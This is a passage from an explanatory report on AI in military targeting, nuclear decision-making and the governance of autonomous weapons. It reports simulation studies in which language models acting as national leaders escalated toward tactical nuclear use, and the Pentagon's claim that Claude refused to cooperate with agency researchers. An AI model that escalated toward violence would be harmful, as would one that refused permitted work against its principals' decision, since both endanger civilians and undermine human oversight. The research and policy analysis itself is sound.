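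He could do so because he knew how a sensible enemy would start a war, which the warning system didn't take into account. He could not ring Washington and ask. The Americans had much more time with the Chinese ship, at least in principle. A freighter at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, and a warship can follow it while someone reads the manifest. Any hurry probably came from the Americans' own plans or from the ship's distance to port.

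### Language models in the role of national leaders

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them act as governments in simulations. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model controlled all eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each country chose from 27 actions, including peace talks, arms purchases and nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

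The researchers gave each action a score, with a full nuclear attack scoring highest, and added up the scores. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and for no obvious reason. In the peaceful setting, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 during the game. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are long obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

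Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

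In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type designed for the battlefield. All-out attacks on the other country happened but were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Opponents responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying.

Payne's findings on time and accidents are the most relevant to false targets. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time, but when it faced a deadline it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games. The simulation also included accidents, which happened in 86 per cent of the games. In an accident, a move went further than the model had chosen, and the opponent had to respond to the unintended escalation.

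Twenty-one games are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample of all such games, a result of 20 out of 21 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent. The games were also between models, under rules that reward winning, and involved no voters or real deaths. The models learned from text that includes a lot of nuclear strategy and fiction about nuclear war, so they may have written what usually happens in such stories. Different instructions might produce calmer leaders. Payne told New Scientist that he didn't think anybody was realistically giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

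Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024). The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices. When the models wrote out the players' discussions, these were poor and the players got along absurdly well, whereas in a real government an adviser who objects is often the one who notices that a report is wrong.

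*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to proliferation and arms control. A test closer to the case of the Chinese ship would give players a false report in official format and count how many ask for the original. Researchers could run it with officers alone, models alone, and officers advised by a model. The last setup matters most, because governments are already likely to use models that way.

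### Reasons and time to step back

Much of the historical record supports sceptics who doubt that a false target would start a war. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (Dan Reiter, 1995) found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 began because one side feared an imminent attack. Governments mostly go to war over things they want, such as territory or security, and a database error doesn't give them a new reason to fight. A leader who would be worse off after a war has good reason to check a report before acting on it and to accept an apology afterwards.

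The incident with the Chinese ship has a precedent. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. China demanded an apology and the United States refused, but nobody fired a shot. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding in 2026 would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. The stronger claim, that the report "almost started a war", comes from one unnamed source.

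Worse errors have also ended without a conflict. In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on the live screens at the North American air defence headquarters, showing a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and established within minutes that there was no attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons, tracked the missile and did not retaliate, although India took two days to admit the mistake.

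This record offers limited reassurance because it is too short to distinguish a high risk of war from a low one. Suppose there have been 20 serious false alarms or accidental attacks between nuclear powers, none of which led to war. By the rule of thumb for tests without an error, the chance of war per incident could still be as high as about 3/20, or 15 per cent. If one dangerous report a year gets through, as in the earlier sum, a 15 per cent chance each time would make war more likely than not within five years. The record is also compatible with a 1 per cent chance, which would mean one war a century on average.

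The sceptics also assume that the leader would rather not fight. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them in the dark. Historians now agree that the attack never happened. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that many of the reported contacts looked doubtful and advised a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that day, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Vietnam. His officials had drafted such a resolution months before.

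The government had time to check the report in 1964, but the report fitted what it already believed and wanted. AI could make this kind of error more likely. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

The sceptics are probably right that a single false target will seldom cause a war between states at peace. Their argument is weaker during a war, when forces are on alert, several countries' ships share the same waters, and leaders expect the worst of each other. That was the situation in the Middle East in the spring of 2026.

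### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the United States and China together, but it isn't a treaty, provides for no inspections and doesn't include Russia.

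Commitments like these rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, with no one in Petrov's position. They are useful because a state may be tempted to build one to deter an attack. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system backs it, because people have less control.

Human control of a nuclear launch doesn't ensure that the information people act on is accurate. Humans made every decision about the Chinese ship, but they relied on a false report. The word "informing" in the American policy matters because it covers the warning and the intelligence as well as the order. The joint statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A stricter commitment could require a person to confirm any warning of a nuclear attack with a second kind of sensor before it reaches a leader.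 In 1983, satellites raised a false alarm, but ground radars correctly showed nothing.

American policy may also have weakened. The three senators criticise the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on AI in national security. The order's accompanying framework banned removing the human from the same nuclear decisions. Congress has since put a similar principle into law through a statement of policy in the defence act for 2025. The statement calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but it contains no penalty and no test for the software that supplies the warning.

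### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, a week after CNN's report, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. Axios reported the agreement, which followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference in names may matter in practice, because talks about superintelligence might not cover a chatbot that misreads a cargo list, which is the kind of incident that has come close to causing a confrontation.

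A hotline between governments can help keep a targeting error from starting a wider conflict. On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty and killed 34 of its crew. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. American aircraft took off towards the Liberty while Soviet warships were also in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow, which the two governments had set up after the Cuban missile crisis, to tell the Soviet leaders what the aircraft were doing.

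It is less certain that the new channel would have helped with the Chinese ship. If American officers believe that a freighter is carrying parts for nuclear weapons, they won't want to warn its government and won't trust a denial. In 1993 China denied the accusation against the Yinhe from the start, and only the inspection settled it. A channel is more useful after a mistake, when one side needs to explain why it fired on the wrong ship and the other has to decide whether to believe the explanation. The explanation will be more convincing if it includes evidence the other side can check, such as the time and position of the attack and the picture that the software mislabelled.

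A military hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. A better agreement would specify who answers at any hour and how soon they must reply, and would state that a call about an accident is not an admission of guilt.

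A call is also much too slow for some of the dangers. In the invented strait, the number of drones doubles about every four minutes, so if the right two officials need an hour to reach each other, the software will have launched every available drone long before they speak. For such encounters, the two governments would need to agree on limits beforehand, such as a minimum distance between drones or a ban on automatic fire at crewed ships. They could then use the channel to report a breach while there is still time to recall the drones.

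## Setting rules for human control

A rule that only requires a human decision would have changed nothing in the case of the Chinese ship. A useful rule has to specify what the person must know, how long they have to decide and what they can stop, and an inspector must be able to check afterwards whether the person complied.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. It argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any real sense.

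Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the phrase in more detail in a 2016 paper for the group. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the result they want, how the system works and where they are using it. People must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. An inspector can easily check whether a commander had an up-to-date map. But the paper doesn't set an error rate for "reliable" or a number of seconds for "in time", which an inspector would need to check those requirements.

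This vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, because governments that disagree about particular weapons can all support it. The phrase is still in use. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists it as a way to reduce the risks, along with design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life.

### The American standard

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise those levels of judgment. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment doesn't have to mean manual control.

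Suppose an officer studies a stretch of desert, concludes that the only radars there belong to the enemy, and launches a weapon that hunts radars for an hour. The officer has exercised judgment, but if nobody can recall the weapon, nobody controls it during that hour, and it would probably fail Article 36's test.

An inspector could check some of the directive's requirements. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions training that covers the system's limitations in realistic conditions, controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and tests of both hardware and software. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some are exempt, such as supervised systems that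 defend ships and bases against sudden attack. Outsiders can't judge how strict these reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the original 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the current version, from January 2023, did not radically change the policy. Even the Pentagon describes the policy inaccurately. It told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

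The directive's main weakness on targeting errors is that it covers only weapon systems, so a separate program like Maven, which proposes targets to a person, seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the linked steps from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover the kind of software that recommended the school in Minab as a target, but senior officials might have to review many routine updates.

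The directive is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that systems in use should be robust, steerable and controllable. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how Hegseth would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In late September, after the deadline, officials were still working on the revision, according to a Washington Post story relayed by Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The 2023 text was apparently still in force.

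### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define meaningful human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two conditions for a weapon or targeting process, called tracking and tracing.

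Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If we shouldn't attack a building because it is a school, then the fact that it is a school should change the result of the process. In Minab it didn't, although the school's walls and football pitch were visible in satellite pictures.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it didn't do at the time. Anyone who believed this didn't understand the system well enough to meet this condition.

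By this definition, a person's approval of an attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. An approval given in 20 seconds can fail both conditions, and a weapon that chooses its own target could in principle meet them. Campaigners who want a person to approve every attack will find this hard to accept.

Both conditions can be tested in practice. To test tracking, examiners could copy 100 files on real barracks, add to each copy a fact showing that the building is now a school, and mix the copies into a reviewer's ordinary practice work. If 30 of the altered files still get approval, the process misses that fact 30 per cent of the time, whether the fault lies with the software or the people. To test tracing, an examiner could ask the commander three questions before a strike: what share of the software's targets were false when last measured, what evidence supports this target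 besides the evidence the software used, and what would make the commander cancel.

The tests do not specify which reasons are morally relevant. An army that wanted to terrorise civilians could build a system that responded perfectly to its wishes. The law of armed conflict is the obvious source for a minimum list of relevant reasons.

### Safeguards for software that proposes targets

Some safeguards take very little of a reviewer's time, while others mean giving up real targets. The figures in the examples below are invented, except those from the war with Iran.

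To catch entries that were once true but are now out of date, the system stores the date when somebody last observed each fact and holds back any target whose use nobody has checked within a set period. The main burden is rechecking. If a database has 10,000 targets and a one-year limit, analysts must recheck 27 a day, which takes seven people if each check takes two hours. A five-year limit would need only one or two people, but if 3 per cent of buildings change use each year, about 7 per cent of the entries would be wrong at any time, compared with 1.5 per cent under the one-year limit. Analysts should also have to write down what the building is used for and how they know, because several reviews of the Minab school left its entry unchanged.

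Labels on AI-written intelligence, such as the report on the Chinese ship, help readers catch fabrications and keep them from trusting a chatbot's answer as much as an analyst's. Labels are easy to add, but if models help to write 95 per cent of reports, readers will stop noticing a general notice at the top. It would be more useful to mark each sentence that a model wrote and show whether a person had checked it against the original. Software should add these marks automatically, since analysts may leave them off or lose them when they copy text into a new report.

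An automatic no-strike check compares a target's location with lists of protected places. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one built by Palantir, which searches a circle around the target. The search always includes the global no-strike list, but users choose the radius, any other data and the number of checks. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations and recent photographs from social media or aid organisations.

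These checks produce false alarms, and the number rises quickly with the radius. In a town with 20 protected places per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 100 metres contains 0.6 of them on average, and a 500-metre radius takes in about 16. Operators who see 16 warnings for every target will soon ignore them. The system should therefore give a separate warning, which only a senior officer can dismiss, if the target itself is a protected place. The rules should also set a minimum radius, or a busy command could shrink the circle until the warnings stopped.

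A log of rejected targets helps reviewers catch repeated mistakes. Software that proposes an apple store as a target one day may propose it again the next, to a reviewer who doesn't know that a colleague has already rejected it. The log also gives engineers examples of errors to correct. Recording the reason for a rejection takes about a minute, but officers may be reluctant because the log could become evidence against a commander who later attacks a rejected target. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems, covered in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, requires a signed explanation for any rejected request. A similar rule for targets should also require explanations for approvals, so that rejecting a target isn't more work than approving it.

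A minimum review time prevents reviewers from approving a target before they could have read the evidence. For example, the system could lock the "approve" button for ten minutes after a reviewer opens the folder. At the average pace in Iran of about 380 targets a day, the reviews would take 63 hours of staff time a day, or eight people working one shift each. Reviewers could still spend the ten minutes on something else, so the system should also record which documents they opened. A command can find a suitable minimum by planting errors in practice folders. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of them in two minutes, 70 per cent in ten and 72 per cent in thirty, ten minutes is about right. Dynamic targets will sometimes need an exemption, but the rule has failed if most targets get one.

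A second, independent source is probably the most valuable of these safeguards because it can expose an error that runs through everything in the folder. But requiring one also means missing some real targets. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are real. In the time available, a second source confirms 63 of the real ones and wrongly confirms one of the ten false ones. Requiring confirmation cuts the share of false targets from 10 per cent to 1.6 per cent, but the army gives up 27 real targets, at least for that day. That loss may be small if they are storage sheds but serious if they are loaded rocket launchers.

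A cap on daily targets doesn't catch any particular error, but it protects the time that the other checks need. A command can calculate it from its staff:

daily cap = reviewers × hours each works / hours per target

A cap lets lawful targets survive until the next day, and some of them may fire overnight. Commanders could also evade a cap by counting a compound of ten buildings as one target, so each building or object should count separately.

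A command may refuse a cap or a second source because it would lose targets, but that reason doesn't apply to dates, labels, automatic checks and logs. Those four measures would have addressed much of what went wrong in Minab and with the Chinese ship.

### Limits on weapons that choose their own target

People have to set limits on an autonomous weapon before they launch it, because nobody approves its individual targets. In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wanted states to confine such weapons to places without civilians and ensure that people could supervise them and switch them off.

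The limit on area matters because a weapon that searches more ground meets more things it can mistake for a target. If it wrongly identifies each civilian object with probability f, independently of the others, its chance of making at least one such mistake among n objects is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a weapon mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for missile launchers, and a region has two civilian lorries per square kilometre. If the weapon searches four square kilometres, it scans eight lorries and has about an 8 per cent chance of misidentifying at least one. Searching 100 square kilometres raises the number of lorries to 200 and the chance to about 87 per cent.

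A limit on duration has a similar effect, because new lorries keep driving into the area. The commander's knowledge also goes out of date. A road that was empty at six in the morning may have school buses on it at eight.

Limiting the number of attacks can stop a weapon from repeating a mistake, though it can't prevent the first one. If the limit is one attack, a person can look at the result before launching the weapon again.

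The limit on target type determines what counts as a successful strike. An air-defence radar is military by nature, but a lorry or fuel tank may be military or civilian depending on who uses it, and a camera usually can't show that.

All four limits make the weapon less effective militarily. A launcher can drive out of the permitted area, a short search may end just before the launcher appears, and a weapon limited to one attack can't destroy a convoy. If the weapon may attack only tanks, the enemy can move its troops in vans. The limit on area also works only if the weapon can determine its position, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation. The weapon then needs another way to locate itself, and should disarm itself if it can't.

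A reported Ukrainian test shows the risk of setting no limit on target type. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, says a drone maker confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. The same instructions would have applied to an ambulance or a soldier trying to surrender.

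### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had directed it towards a particular petrol station, according to a New York Times investigation reported in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone's onboard software then reportedly chose what to attack there, probably propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded.

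Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Times journalists saw two drones from earlier attacks that had failed to explode, and that both contained a small Nvidia computer suitable for running AI models. The Ukrainians also found no antennas for remote control. That alone is weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone can also fly a programmed route. More important evidence came from an unencrypted computer, where the Ukrainians found pictures of terrain and code which, according to experts, showed that developers had trained the system to recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks.

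This is fairly good evidence that Russia has built such a system. The evidence that the system chose the target on 6 July is weaker, since it comes from Ukrainian officers and specialists and partly from other drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. Digital Trends repeats her assessment but omits the condition that the findings be confirmed.

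If the account is right, most of the limits would not have prevented the deaths. The operators had restricted the area to one petrol station, already a very narrow limit. The drone could attack only once, because it destroyed itself. Its flight time is unknown, but a short limit would have made little difference, since the drone was already heading for the place its operators had chosen.

Only the limit on target type would clearly have ruled out the attack. Propane tanks at a petrol station are normally civilian objects, and no report suggests that soldiers were using these. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly, in which case the false target came from the people who put propane tanks on its list and sent the weapon to a petrol station. A rule against using such weapons near civilians would also have ruled it out, and would have reduced the risk to civilians from a miss.

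If someone had been required to verify each target, a person watching the drone's video might have noticed people nearby and steered it away. But the operators had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, so they might well have approved the strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that UN negotiators removed such a requirement from their draft in September.

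### What commanders would lose

Jamming is the most common argument for letting a drone choose its own target. If the enemy blocks the radio link, the operator can no longer see through the camera or approve anything. Commonly, the operator picks the target while the link still works, and the software follows it for the last part of the flight. Ukrainian units have begun using jam-resistant drones that steer themselves at the end, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026). Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam but which limits their range. Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate the steering, but a reason to automate the choice of target only if the target comes into view after the link has failed.

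There may be no time for a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile. If a missile flies at 900 metres a second and a ship detects it 18 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds. A large drone attack may also require too many approvals. If 500 drones arrive within five minutes and each approval takes ten seconds, the defenders need 17 people just to give approvals. It makes more sense for a commander to approve fire in advance against a certain kind of object in a certain part of the sky, and to keep a person ready to switch the system off. These limits still have to be set carefully, because a Patriot battery mistook a British bomber for a missile in 2003.

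Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a four-star general had to approve every bomb. He said the United States passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of the restrictive rules. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. These drawbacks came from strict limits on civilian harm and on who could approve a strike, so they don't show that checking whether a target is real takes too long.

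Deptula also expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. If each review took half an hour, checking 10,000 targets a day would require 625 people working eight-hour shifts. He thinks tools for protecting civilians would be of little use against an invasion fleet or a buried command post. That is a good reason to reserve the slowest checks for targets that could be civilian. But a Pentagon official told the same magazine that relying on speed brings "a much higher risk for civilians", and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

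Some officers fear that an opponent without such limits would shoot first. This is a serious concern when drones fight drones, because a few seconds could decide the outcome. It is much less convincing for strikes on buildings, where an army gains hardly anything by acting faster. The duty to protect civilians also still applies when the other side ignores it.

### A supplier that set its own limits

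Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude through its supply terms. The Pentagon wanted the model available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon replied that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

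In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company's products from military contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was invalid and that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

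The Pentagon told the appeals court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found the concern reasonable and held that this law doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also concluded that the designation was made because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

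The Pentagon has since told MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling, while the California ruling remained in place.

Both sides were worried about reliability. Anthropic feared the model would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared it would refuse to work when soldiers needed it. The Pentagon has a point that a private company shouldn't be able to interrupt a lawful operation. But the case for excluding Anthropic was weaker than it sounds, because the company later resolved the refusals and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

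One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard if others will take its place. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists military agreements with SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, and OpenAI had reportedly replaced Anthropic by September. A refusal can delay a military use of AI or make it public, but it can't set a rule for the whole military. A supplier could instead agree to a contract that bans autonomous attacks wherever Pentagon policy requires human approval. Such a contract would protect very little at present, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, and the Pentagon must now review the directive every year.

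## Treaty limits on autonomous targeting

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind every state that joined it, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, which binds no other country. Since 2014, governments have discussed such a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Its rules on particular weapons are in protocols, separate agreements attached to the main text. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol that all the others want.

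After three informal meetings, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but a review conference in December 2021 failed to open negotiations on a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. Few states supported a US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct instead, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks.

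In 2023 the parties asked the group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts would draft what an agreement might contain and leave open whether it would be binding.

### What the Red Cross would forbid

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first ban would cover weapons with effects that users can't predict well enough to limit. It might include a weapon that kept learning after launch, because the software that chose the target would differ from the version engineers had tested.

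The second ban is on weapons that attack people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would cover any system that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile (the description its software searches for) represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. It is unlawful to attack a soldier who has surrendered or collapsed wounded, but a sensor may still register him as a man in uniform. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

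All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that trip but not once it goes back to carrying civilians, although it looks the same from above in both cases.

One objection to the second ban is that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and a machine doesn't shoot out of fear or anger. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. That could be true of a weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do, but there is little public evidence that any weapon can. The limit to military objects has a clearer drawback, because a person would have to approve any attack on a lorry carrying rockets, and heavy jamming could prevent that approval.

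### The elements agreed in September 2026

The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. (The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition and doesn't treat them as official records.) His summary, the delegates' statements and the more detailed July draft, which the ICRC went through by paragraph, give these main elements:

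| Subject | What the element requires | What states left out or open |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers weapon systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without a person intervening | Later talks may revise it |
| Existing law | The law of armed conflict applies to these weapons | How each rule applies in practice |
| Prohibitions | No use if the attacker can't anticipate and limit the effects as that law requires | A ban on targeting people and a limit to objects that are military by nature |
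| Human control | People exercise judgement and control, directly or indirectly, so that attacks comply with the law | Some of the practical guidance |
| Legal review | Each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations | When a modified system needs another review |
| Testing and design | States reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and people can understand its use and likely effects | Technical standards for tests, and limits on systems that change their own mission |
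| Accountability | Responsibility for the weapon's use stays with people and states | How to put this into practice |

States kept cutting the draft text on autonomous weapons until the last evening. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

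The July draft also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions. In den Bosch's summary of the final report refers more loosely to people being able to understand a weapon's use and effects in different circumstances. The difference matters for false targets because a state could explain in general terms how a missile detector works without discovering that it fails from a new angle, as the US Air Force's program did. Tests in varied conditions would probably reveal that failure.

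None of the elements is binding. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye said that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has. Türkiye hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, so it doesn't accept that the paragraph on legal reviews subjects it to the Protocol's duty to conduct them.

The ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The definition is more of an achievement, because it is hard to write a treaty while states disagree about which weapons they are discussing. The United States said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us". Austria still called the outcome well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

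### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

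The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The Turkish news site Anews reports that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, which could be a binding protocol.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak. The group now has to produce an instrument, while under its previous mandate it had to produce only elements of one. But a state that opposes binding rules can work on the text for two years and then argue that it should be voluntary. If the 2028 recommendation also needs consensus, the governments that blocked the proposal in November can block a protocol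 again.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate and called the conference a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and objected that the parties had excluded campaigners and observers from many of the discussions. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing protocols.

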